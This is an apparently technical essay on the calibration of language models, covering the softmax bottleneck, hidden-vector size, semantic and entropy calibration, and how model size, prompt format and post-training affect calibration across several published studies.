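A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, from one hidden vector that may have only a few hundred entries in a small model. The output layer therefore can't adjust each token's probability separately, a limit that two-outcome classifiers don't have. Still, even small models have been fairly well calibrated on ordinary text. Size has made more difference to calibration on facts and exam questions, but it is less clear that capacity is the reason.

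### What the output layer can correct

Let V be the size of the vocabulary and d the length of the hidden vector h. The output layer multiplies h by a matrix W with V rows and d columns, and a softmax turns the resulting logits into probabilities:

z = W h.

Each token has its own row of W, called its output vector, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with h.

Dividing W by a constant divides every logit by that constant, so the family contains every temperature-scaled version of its members. The layer can also shift the logits, because adding a fixed vector u to h adds Wu to z. But u has only d entries, so it can produce only a small share of all possible shifts. With V = 50,000 and d = 512, a forecast has 49,999 free numbers (adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the forecast), while the hidden vector has only 512. The layer therefore usually can't make a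 correction that needs a different change for each token.

A small example shows how this can cause miscalibration. Suppose there are three tokens, A, B and C, and three equally common contexts. In each context, a different token comes next 80% of the time, and the other two each come next 10% of the time. The hidden vector has a single entry, which the network can set freely in each context. Log loss is then lowest when the output vectors are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. These figures come from solving the example, not from a paper.

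| Context | True probabilities of A, B, C | Log-loss optimum with d = 1 | A calibrated member of the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.75 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Log loss | 0.639 | 0.825 | 0.846 |

A single number can shift probability between A and C, but it cannot give B more than 1/3. In the second context, the optimum therefore assigns 1/3 to each token, although B comes next 80% of the time. The calibrated member in the last column doesn't distinguish the second context from the third, and its log loss is higher. As with the overlapping uniforms, minimizing log loss selects the more informative member even though it is miscalibrated. A hidden vector with two entries can represent the true probabilities exactly.

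If the network can choose the best hidden vector for each context, the slope of the log loss in h is zero there, which means

Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) wᵢ = 0.

Here pᵢ is the forecast for token i, qᵢ is its true probability in that context, and wᵢ is its output vector. The forecast therefore gives the right value for the average output vector of the next token. In the example, this means the difference between the probabilities of A and C is correct (0.7, 0 and −0.7 in the three contexts), but it puts no condition on B. In a larger model, it also makes the total probability of some sets of tokens correct. For example, if some vector u has dot product 1 with every digit's output vector and 0 with every other output vector, the total probability of the digits is correct in every context.

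A real network can't choose h freely for each context, because the same parameters produce all of its hidden vectors. The usual conditions on W still hold at the population optimum, so the best temperature is still 1. But a token's average forecast need not match its frequency, because the formula W h has no separate constant for each token. In the example, B's forecast averages 0.24, although B makes up a third of all tokens.

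### The softmax bottleneck

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit and worked out when it applies. Their condition uses a matrix of the log of each token's true probability in each context, with one row per context and one column per token. If d is less than the rank of this matrix minus one, the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context, however powerful its other layers are. The matrix for the three-token example has rank 3, so d = 1 is too small.

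Yang and colleagues could not prove that the matrix for natural language has a high rank, because nobody knows the true probabilities. They argue that it probably does, because the next word depends on context in many ways. For example, "korea" often follows "north" in a news article on international politics but not in a textbook on American history. They also tested a model that averages the outputs of several softmaxes, which removes the rank limit. On Penn Treebank, a small corpus widely used to test language models, it lowered perplexity (the exponential of the log loss) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters, a drop in log loss of about 0.05 nats per token.

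The bottleneck makes miscalibration possible but doesn't guarantee it, as the last column of the three-token table shows.

There is better evidence that the bottleneck raises the loss of small models. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, studied Pythia, a set of open models of different sizes trained on the same corpus, the Pile. They froze everything below the output layer in several pre-trained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Performance began to drop noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. A model with fewer than 1,000 hidden dimensions always has this limit, because the rank of its output layer can't exceed its number of hidden dimensions.

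They also estimated how many dimensions text might need by tabulating which tokens follow each four-token sequence. Approximating this table with a matrix of rank 1,000 to 2,000 halved the error, but the error became negligible only at ranks of 10,000 to 15,000. However, the loss doesn't depend strongly on this error. With Pythia's one-billion-parameter model, even a rather poor approximation of the output matrix gave acceptable performance.

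Godey and colleagues measured loss, not calibration, but one of their findings affects how to interpret calibration results for small models. In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss on the Pile fell for most of training and then rose. For the 160-million-parameter model, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 30.5 at the best checkpoint and 33.4 at the last. The last checkpoint of such a model is not the population optimum of its family, since the same network had a lower loss earlier. Any miscalibration in it could come from this late deterioration rather than from a lack of capacity.

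### Hidden size and overconfidence

A short hidden vector might also stop a model from being confident. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, prove a lower limit on the entropy (the spread) of a model's forecasts. Suppose W can stretch a vector by at most a factor σ_C, and no entry of h exceeds σ_h in size. Then the logits, taken together as a vector, have a length of at most ρ√d, where ρ = σ_C σ_h. The most concentrated forecast puts all of this length into favouring one token over the others, which gives that token a probability of about

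1 / (1 + V · exp(−ρ√d)).

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and ρ = 0.25, the highest probability the model can give any token is 0.39 if d = 2,048 and 0.986 if d = 4,096. The smaller model would be underconfident wherever the next token is nearly certain.

But if ρ is 0.5 instead of 0.25, the smaller model can give a token a probability of 0.99998. Log loss doesn't keep ρ at 0.25, since training can make W larger. Huang and colleagues note that a temperature below 1 has the same effect. The limit therefore applies only if something else, such as a penalty on large weights, keeps the logits small. Hidden size alone doesn't stop the population optimum from being confident.

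They use the theorem to explain a result about label smoothing, which discourages confident forecasts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to follow instructions. Label smoothing improved the calibration of the largest model but helped the two smaller ones much less. This would make sense if the smaller models weren't very overconfident to begin with.

Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this explanation well. It has about two billion parameters, a hidden vector with 2,304 entries and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the theorem suggests it should have difficulty becoming overconfident. Yet it had by far the highest ECE of the models in the table below. The figures are for MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, with five worked examples before each question.

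| Fine-tuning data | Label smoothing | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | No | 0.134 | 0.113 | 0.343 |
| Alpaca | Yes | 0.094 | 0.073 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | No | 0.096 | 0.050 | 0.341 |
| Tulu 3 | Yes | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | No | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.353 |
| OpenHermes | Yes | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

Huang and colleagues attribute this to a feature of Gemma2 that shrinks large logits. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with their theorem, because smaller logits should make a model less confident. A capacity limit can't explain the miscalibration, because the ECE falls from 0.34 to 0.02 when the same network trains on the same data with smoothed labels.

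Fine-tuning also changes the distribution on which the model minimises its loss, so an instruction-tuned model is a poor test of how log loss affects a base model. Huang and colleagues find that instruction tuning makes models noticeably more overconfident on MMLU, regardless of the tuning data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports increasing overconfidence on a multilingual version of MMLU in every language tested.

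### The rescaling argument for base models

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple justification for expecting base models to be calibrated. It treats a model as a probability distribution over whole responses, some of which are errors. E is the set of all these errors, and A is the set of responses that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, the probability each error would have under a uniform distribution over E.

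Let P̂ be the total probability that the model gives to A, and P the share of training responses that fall in A. Their measure of miscalibration is δ = |P̂ − P|. Now multiply the probability of every response in A by a factor s and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The expected log loss changes by

ln(1 − P̂ + s P̂) − P ln s.

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is P̂ − P, so unless δ is zero, some other value of s gives a lower loss. For example, if the model generates responses from A 60% of the time but they make up only 50% of the training data, setting s = 2/3 corrects the mismatch and lowers the loss by about 0.020 nats per response.

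So a model at a minimum of the log loss must have δ = 0, provided its family contains the rescaled versions. Kalai and colleagues state this condition explicitly, expecting a small δ for any class of models "powerful enough to approximate such simple rescaling". The condition is again closure under recalibration, here for a single one-parameter map.

The rescaling is simple to write down but not necessarily simple for a language model to compute. A model produces a response one token at a time. To rescale whole responses, it would have to multiply the probability of each candidate token by

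1 + (s − 1) r,

where r is the chance that a response continuing with that token will end up in A, and then normalise. The network would therefore have to predict, at each token, how probable its finished response will be. It would also need an output layer that can make the required change to each token's logit. A large network may manage a good approximation to this, but a small one might not. (This step is an inference from the argument, not part of the paper.)

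Even where the condition holds, δ = 0 is much weaker than calibration. Kalai and colleagues note that δ is measured at only one threshold, whereas ECE covers all levels of confidence, and that a uniform distribution over all responses also has δ = 0. When they extend the argument to prompts, they use a single factor s for all of them, so a model could be overconfident about birthdays and underconfident about chemistry and still have δ = 0 because the two errors cancel.

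OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 have been cited as evidence that base models are calibrated. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and less so after reinforcement learning. But GPT-4 is a very large model, so these results don't show whether small models are calibrated.

Their paper also includes an example of a very limited model that can be calibrated. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it must give the same forecast after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". Kalai and colleagues prove that if the two prompts are equally common, any trigram model completes them wrongly at least half the time. But the log-loss optimum is calibrated, because it gives "her mind" and "his mind" a probability of 1/2 each. A trigram model has a separate forecast for each pair of preceding words, so it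 is closed under recalibration, like a decision tree.

### Ordinary text, facts and exam questions

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides the most controlled comparison of sizes. It tested eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. For ordinary text, the researchers drew 100,000 samples from the Pile's development and test sets, picked a random position in each, and compared the model's confidence in its top-ranked token with how often that token was correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.1 for every model, and the difference between the smallest and the largest was minor.

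With a sample of this size, sampling noise adds at most about 0.004 to the ECE. An ECE just below 0.1 is not negligible, since it is not far below that of logistic regression on the overlapping uniforms. The result therefore shows that small models aren't drastically miscalibrated on ordinary text, but it doesn't rule out a capacity limit. It also covers only the top-ranked token, and the three-token example shows that a short hidden vector may distort the probabilities of the other tokens more.

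Zhu and colleagues suggest that calibration is good on ordinary text because the training corpus is so large and varied that a model can hardly become overconfident on it. They also followed a single 1.4-billion-parameter model through training. Its ECE fell very early and then stayed low, while its accuracy kept rising. So a network can be calibrated long before it is accurate, which fits the conjecture by Błasiok and colleagues that the corrections that matter most for ordinary text are easy to learn.

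Model size had a clearly stronger effect on predicting facts than on predicting ordinary text. When the task was to predict the first token of a named entity in a Wikipedia passage, larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated.

On MMLU, the ECE fell steadily as the models grew, although all of them scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. This improvement in calibration seems to come from larger models being less confident rather than more accurate. If a model is right a quarter of the time at every level of confidence, and its confidence is never below 0.25, its ECE is its average confidence minus 0.25. A model that assigned 0.25 to every option on every question would therefore have an ECE close to zero.

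Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other model families. Calibration improved steadily with size in Llama 2, OPT and FLAN-T5, but there were exceptions among the first Llama models. The researchers conclude that factors other than size may affect the trend.

### Multiple choice and answer format

The best-known evidence that larger language models are better calibrated comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic team tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all trained on 850 billion tokens. The main test used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language-model tasks. The prompt labelled each option with a letter, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave to that option's letter. ECE fell as model size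 increased in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was best when the model could see all the options before choosing and each answer was a single token. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibrated probabilities if the model had to write the answer itself, because the probability of one answer would then be split between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration considerably worse.

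Two other facts make it harder to attribute the effect of size to capacity. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across BIG-Bench tasks, so good calibration isn't simply a by-product of doing well. They also left out models with fewer than 800 million parameters because these performed poorly on many of the tasks, but a capacity limit would be easiest to see in those models.

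He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, explain why format has such a large effect. They tested Llama base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven tasks, with no solved examples or with five. Large models given five examples were the best calibrated. Without examples, the models were underconfident on MMLU when the answer was a bare letter, because they gave the answer letters a low total probability. Base models learn to continue text, and many continuations of an exam question don't begin with an answer letter.

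He and colleagues therefore write the probability of an answer as a product:

P(answer) = P(answer | the response is a letter) × P(the response is a letter).

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance to starting its answer with a letter, and puts 80% of that on B. Its stated probability for B is then 0.32. If it is right on 80% of such questions, it looks underconfident by 0.48, even though its choice among the letters is perfectly calibrated. Putting five examples in the prompt brings the chance of starting with a letter close to 1, so the result then depends on how the model chooses among the letters. Asking for answers in the form "(A)" has a similar effect, because the opening bracket settles the format before the model chooses a letter.

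The gap in ECE between prompts with no examples and prompts with five was especially wide for the larger Llama models, so the apparent benefit of size depends on the prompt. A small model that hasn't learned the format from five examples could also look miscalibrated just because it puts some probability on tokens other than the answer letters. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all the letters would remove that part of the error.

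*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found a similar trend earlier in T5 and UnifiedQA, two families of question-answering models with up to 11 billion parameters. The larger models were usually both more accurate and better calibrated. Previous work had found the opposite in image classifiers, and the paper suggests that the amount of data explains the difference. An image network can run out of new training images, but a language model has so much text that extra capacity helps it fit the true distribution and not just the sample.

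### Fine-tuned classifiers

If the advantage of larger language models depends on the amount of data, they should lose it when they train on a small dataset. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) partly tested this in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*. They compared base versions (109 to 140 million parameters) and large versions (335 to 350 million) of five pre-trained text encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each model as a classifier with log loss for up to five epochs, or passes through the data, using six random seeds.

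| Task | Training examples | Large versions on similar data | Large versions on data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 25,000 | Slightly worse calibrated | Better calibrated |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 392,702 | Slightly worse calibrated | Better calibrated |
| Most plausible continuation of a sentence | 73,546 | Clearly better calibrated | Better calibrated |

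The first two rows fit the idea that spare capacity leads to overfitting. Even the smallest of these networks has thousands of parameters per film review, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause of miscalibration. Temperature scaling was also the most effective of the four corrections tested, which suggests overfitting or some other failure to reach the population optimum.

The amount of fine-tuning data doesn't explain the third row as well, because that training set is smaller than the one in the second row. Something else must also affect whether size helps. Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger models are more aware of their uncertainty when reasoning, but this mostly restates the result.

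Results for multilingual question answering are also mixed. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) concludes that calibration improves with size, but its figures for the encoder XLM-R show the reverse. On XQuAD, the large version had an ECE of 0.216 and the base version 0.124. On TyDiQA, the figures were 0.203 and 0.148. The large version was more accurate on both datasets.

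### When a smaller model looks better calibrated

Comparisons between different model families are harder to interpret. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) tested several open models on generated answers to questions. Within the Llama and Llama 2 families, the largest model was better calibrated than the smaller ones on short answers, though not necessarily on longer text. But GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower ECE and Brier score than much larger models from other families, including the 30-billion-parameter Llama.

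This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT2-XL had better token probabilities. The test scores each model's confidence that its own answer is right, so each model is scored on a different set of events. A model that is right 10% of the time and always assigns a confidence of 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.09, while one that is right half the time and always assigns 0.5 has a score of 0.25. Both are calibrated, but the less accurate model has the lower score. The Llama models were more accurate than GPT2-XL.

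Liu and colleagues also measured confidence by the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, rather than their product, so that long answers wouldn't automatically receive low confidence. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the model gives the whole answer a probability of 0.36, but the geometric mean is 0.6. A model with perfectly calibrated token probabilities could therefore look overconfident by this measure, and the degree of overconfidence would depend on how its tokenizer splits the answers. The model families also differ in their training data, so size is only one of several possible explanations.

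The paper's own correction, LitCab, is more informative about capacity. It adds a new matrix times the last hidden vector to the logits, plus a constant for each token, and trains the matrix and constants on correct and incorrect answers for a particular task. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, LitCab lowered the ECE of Llama2-7B from 0.171 to 0.101, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.165.

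Adding a matrix to the output layer is the same as choosing a different W. So, apart from the constants, a network of the same size with the same hidden vectors can be much better calibrated on these questions by this measure. Ordinary training minimised the loss on all text, of which these questions are only a small part, so it didn't produce that W.

### From size to capacity

If larger models are better calibrated on a benchmark, the smaller ones may still have had enough capacity to do well on it, but may have used that capacity for something that lowered the training loss more. One can use the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to estimate how much calibration on a rare kind of text is worth.

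Suppose that one training token in a million is the answer to a multiple-choice question, and that a model gives a probability of 0.8 to answers that are right 60% of the time. Correcting this would reduce the average loss by 0.105 nats on those tokens, but by only about 10⁻⁷ nats over the whole corpus. The table compares the corpus-wide reduction with the reduction from adding one parameter under the scaling law.

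| Parameters | Loss saved by one more parameter (nats) | Most parameters worth spending on the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | about 38 |
| 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | about 420,000 |

In the smaller model, 38 parameters are unlikely to be enough to recognise an exam question and adjust the confidence of the answer, but 420,000 in the larger model might be. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the calculation treats parameters as if they could be divided among separate tasks, so only the contrast between the rows is meaningful. Still, it suggests how a small model could be well calibrated on average text and badly calibrated on a benchmark, even at its log-loss optimum. Zhu and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Pythia, where model size had little effect on calibration for ordinary text and more for facts and exam questions.

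Other explanations also fit the pattern. The smaller Pythia models may have degraded late in training, as Godey and colleagues observed, or they may have handled the answer format poorly. Larger models also memorize more from a single exposure, which would help them with facts that appear only once or twice in the corpus.

Temperature scaling on a benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. At the population optimum, the best temperature is 1 for the training distribution as a whole, but it can be above 1 on exam questions and below 1 on other text. So even if changing the temperature fixes calibration on MMLU, a capacity limit could still have caused the miscalibration.

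A more direct test would take the lowest-loss checkpoint of each Pythia model and measure how much more a flexible recalibration map reduces log loss on ordinary held-out text than the best temperature does. If this extra reduction shrinks steadily as model size increases, that would be good evidence of a capacity limit. Repeating the measurement with output layers of limited rank on a large frozen model, as in the experiment by Godey and colleagues, would then show how much of that limit comes from the short hidden vector and how much from the layers below it.

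## Calibration of whole answers and long texts

A language model can have well-calibrated next-token probabilities without giving a usable probability for a whole answer, because it splits the answer's probability between wordings such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Correcting the model's confidence in the answer means changing many token probabilities together, which is harder for a network than correcting one. Base models of almost every size have still been well calibrated on short answers, but they are miscalibrated on long texts, and their calibration there improves only slowly with size.

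### Confidence in an answer

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, measures a model's confidence by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping them by meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, the semantic confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with a confidence of 0.7, the largest group's answer is right 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

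More formally, a collapsing function B assigns each response z to a question x to one of K groups. The probability of group k is the total probability of all its wordings:

πₓ(k) = sum of p(z | x) over all responses z with B(x, z) = k.

Let k* be the most probable group, v its probability and y the reference answer. The calibration condition is then

P(B(x, y) = k* | v) = v.

This covers only the top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration over all the groups is too much to expect, because even estimating it would be intractable with many possible answers.

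### Changing the confidence one token at a time

Suppose that on some set of questions a model has a confidence of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. It could correct this by multiplying the probability of every response in the largest group by 0.643 and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. Its confidence would then be 0.6, and its log loss would decrease by 0.023 nats per answer.

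Nakkiran and colleagues write the factor as e^{τ(v)}, where τ can be any function of the confidence v with values between −1 and 1. The correction adds τ(v) to the logit of the confidence and leaves the relative probabilities of different wordings within a group unchanged. Unlike in Kalai and colleagues' argument, each level of confidence has its own factor, so errors at different levels can't cancel.

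A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no choice of τ lowers its log loss on whole responses (Theorem 7). This extends the result that a model is calibrated exactly when recalibration cannot lower its loss. The theorem holds for any grouping B, including one unrelated to meaning.

Theorem 10 translates the correction into a change to each token's probability. Let g be the chance that a response will end up in group k* if it continues with a particular candidate token. Then

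new probability of the token ∝ old probability × [1 + (e^τ(v) − 1) · g].

This has the same form as the token-level version of Kalai and colleagues' rescaling. The table applies it, with invented probabilities, to the first token of an answer about the capital of France.

| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending at Paris | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
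| "The" | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.786 | 0.524 |
| "Rome" | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.133 |

After "The", the same formula lowers the chance of Paris from 0.60 to 0.49. The total probability of Paris is then 0.343 + 0.524 × 0.49, or 0.6, as required.

To apply the formula, the network must compute v before it generates any tokens, and g for every candidate token at each step. It therefore has to predict its own answer in advance, but it doesn't need the correct answer. Given v and g, the correction takes only a small circuit on top of the model, but Theorem 10 doesn't include the computation needed for v and g, which is probably the hard part for a small network.

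How early the prediction has to come depends on how the answer unfolds. If every candidate token leaves the same chance of reaching the top answer, the factor is the same for all of them and the rescaling cancels it. In "Natalia sold 72 clips", the words before the number hardly affect the number, so nearly all of the correction would take place at "72". (This follows from the formula, but the paper doesn't discuss it.)

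### Proofs and conjectures

The theorems don't prove that trained language models are semantically calibrated. The argument has three steps, and only the last has a full proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can easily predict its own answers, it can easily learn the corrections. | Theorem 10 proves that the corrections are simple to represent, not that they are easy to learn. |
| Pre-training leaves no loss that an easily learned correction could save. | This is an assumption. The 2024 theorem of Błasiok and colleagues on network sizes supports a version about what networks can represent. |
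| If no correction can save loss, the model is semantically calibrated. | Theorem 7 proves this. |

Theorem 7 applies to whatever distribution the test questions come from, but developers train base models on a huge mixture of texts. For a model to be calibrated on trivia and on arithmetic separately, it must also be true that no correction could reduce the trained model's loss by treating the two differently. Nakkiran and colleagues find this plausible because their test sets are easy to tell apart and the training corpus is broad. They don't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because they don't consider it similar enough to the training distribution.

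The assumption about separate datasets is less likely to hold for small models, because using their parameters to correct predictions on rare kinds of question may reduce log loss less than using them elsewhere.

Together, the steps lead to the prediction that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Checking this condition does not require correct answers.

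### Results for base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four datasets. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 has mostly competition-level math problems, TriviaQA has trivia questions, and SimpleQA has factual questions that its creators chose because they were hard for GPT models. Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions, with five worked examples in every prompt.

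The examples showed the model whether to respond with a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, written-out reasoning followed by an answer. For mathematics, a program usually extracted the final answers and compared them as text. In other cases a separate language model, Qwen3-14B, reduced each response to a short answer, and for the factual questions it also judged which answers meant the same thing.

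Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style. The wording of a full sentence varies much more than that of a single word, so this is good evidence that the calibration applies to answers and not just to particular tokens.

The measurements have limited precision. The share of 50 samples that give a particular answer is a noisy estimate of that answer's probability, and taking the largest share biases the estimate upwards. If a model divides its probability equally between two answers, the more frequent one will make up 55.6% of the samples on average, so a perfectly calibrated model would look slightly overconfident. The paper's calibration error also averages over forecasts within about 0.05 of each other. A measured error of 0.02 therefore guarantees only that the forecasts are within 0.07 of calibrated ones, in the sense of the lower distance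 to calibration.

### Small base models

Model size made little difference. Nakkiran and colleagues describe even base models with a billion parameters or fewer as remarkably calibrated. Because developers often don't publish how much data and computing power went into their models, the researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models answering directly. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, larger base models were better calibrated.

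A weak model that is right on 5% of questions can be calibrated by scattering its answers, so that the largest group of answers usually holds about 5% of its probability. A small model won't necessarily scatter its answers, since it could give the same wrong answer every time.

Despite the total of 650, the evidence on very small models is limited, because only three of the base models have a billion parameters or fewer: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and the smallest Gemma 3. The paper refers readers to its Appendix C for a closer look at small models, but in the November 2025 version that appendix only compares three models based on the seven-billion-parameter Mistral. Results for individual small models appear as separate plots in a later appendix.

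There is also an exception. To test their prediction, the researchers took five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a small adapter on each. The method, LoRA, freezes the original network and adds small trainable matrices to its layers. The adapter had to produce, straight from a GSM8K question, the final answers that the original model would have given. Its score on 2,000 held-out questions was

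KL gap = adapter's log loss − entropy of the original model's answers.

The gap is zero if the adapter reproduces the model's answer distribution exactly. Five models and three answer styles gave 15 cases. Models with a small gap were also well calibrated, as predicted. The gap and the calibration error were both large in the cases with written-out reasoning and in one other case, the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences.

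That one case is what a capacity limit should produce, since the smallest network couldn't easily predict its own answers and was miscalibrated. But it is a single model in a single style, and there may be another explanation. Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a direct answer. The researchers removed overlong responses in the short style but don't describe doing so in the full-sentence style.

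### Written-out reasoning

Base models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering (chain of thought), because they were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts often gave other answers. For example, if 32 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 18 make different errors, the model's confidence is 0.64. If the most common answer is right on nearly every such question, the model is underconfident by almost 0.36.

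Theorem 10 explains why training might leave this error in place. By the time the model writes its final answer, the reasoning has usually determined it, so a correction would have to act earlier, by favouring reasoning steps that lead to the most common answer. To do this, the network would have to predict the result of the reasoning before doing it. But a transformer performs a fixed amount of computation before each token, and chain of thought is meant to reach answers that this amount of computation cannot.

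So even a network with billions of parameters can be too limited to recalibrate itself. Whether it is depends on how hard its answers are to predict, and the same models were calibrated on the same mathematics problems when they answered immediately. Among the underconfident cases, calibration error showed little relation to accuracy, except that it tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues aren't sure that this exception is robust.

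### Post-training

Many post-trained models were overconfident, whichever style they used. With written-out reasoning, though, they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 but underconfident on GSM8K.

Reinforcement learning directly rewards overconfidence. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that for some kind of question, answer A is correct 60% of the time and answer B is correct the rest of the time. If the model answers A with probability p and B otherwise, its average reward is 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. At that point the model gives A with confidence 1, but its accuracy is 0.6. This is a simplified case, since developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

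Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example responses with log loss, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. They point out that log loss is proper, unlike the DPO objective.

Fine-tuning with log loss doesn't always preserve calibration, however, as Huang and colleagues' results on exam questions showed.

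### Entropy and log loss on long texts

For a story or an encyclopedia article, grouping by meaning is no longer practical, because almost every sample would be in a group of its own. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use a different test. They compare two averages:

H = average of −ln p(text) over texts that the model generates,

L = average of −ln p(text) over texts that people wrote.

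H is the model's entropy, the log loss it would have if its own distribution were the true one. L is its actual log loss. The model is entropy calibrated if H = L. In the weather example, the informed forecaster's entropy and log loss are both 0.325 nats. The overconfident forecaster's entropy is too low, at 0.098 nats compared with a log loss of 0.409 nats.

This condition is weak because it compares only overall averages, but it is directly connected to recalibration. Temperature scaling can be applied to whole texts by raising the probability of every possible text to a power a and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/a. At a = 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to a is L − H, so if H is greater than L, a temperature slightly below 1 would lower the log loss.

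Language models don't contain this correction, because rescaling would require summing over every possible text. Ordinary temperature scaling is not equivalent, because it changes each token's probabilities separately. A model's temperature can therefore be optimal for individual tokens but wrong for whole texts.

Very small models can pass this test. A trigram model at its population optimum gives each next word the frequency with which it follows the previous two. If the statistics of the text don't change from beginning to end, the model's own writing then contains every three-word sequence as often as real text does, so H = L. The text it writes is still poor. (This example comes from the definition, not from the paper.)

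Modern language models do worse on this measure. Cao and colleagues tested base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a human-written text and continued it, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. The texts were 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 stories written for an online forum, and 5,000 solutions to programming contests.

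The models' log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly over the course of human text, but the entropy per token kept rising when they generated their own. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. A model trains only on human text but generates from its own slightly odd output, which makes the next token odder still. In samples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, passages with very high entropy were incoherent, and those with very low entropy were repetitive or copied from the training data.

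The same process may contribute to underconfidence after a model writes out its reasoning. In both cases a long output is more random than it should be, while errors build up less in short answers. Neither paper tests this connection.

### Why size helps so slowly

Cao and colleagues explain the effect of scale with a simple model. It learns from m tokens drawn from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has probability proportional to 1/i^α. It then generates text by sampling from those tokens. If it produces one that it saw only once in training, everything it generates afterwards has higher entropy.

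If q is the chance of producing such a token at each step, and derailing adds c nats of entropy per token, then the extra entropy at step t is about qtc while qt is small. Miscalibration is therefore proportional to q. For large m, an old result on sampling from power laws gives

q ≈ C · m^(1/α − 1),

where C depends only on α. With α = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and ten times as much data reduces q by a factor of about 2.2. With α = 1.1, the exponent is −0.09, and the factor is only 1.2. More data makes some rare tokens familiar, but it also brings in new ones. In real text, the rare items might be unusual facts or ideas instead of single words.

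If developers increase model size and data together, calibration error should follow the same power law in model size. The table compares the predicted exponents with those fitted to the models. An exponent near zero means that model size has almost no effect on calibration error.

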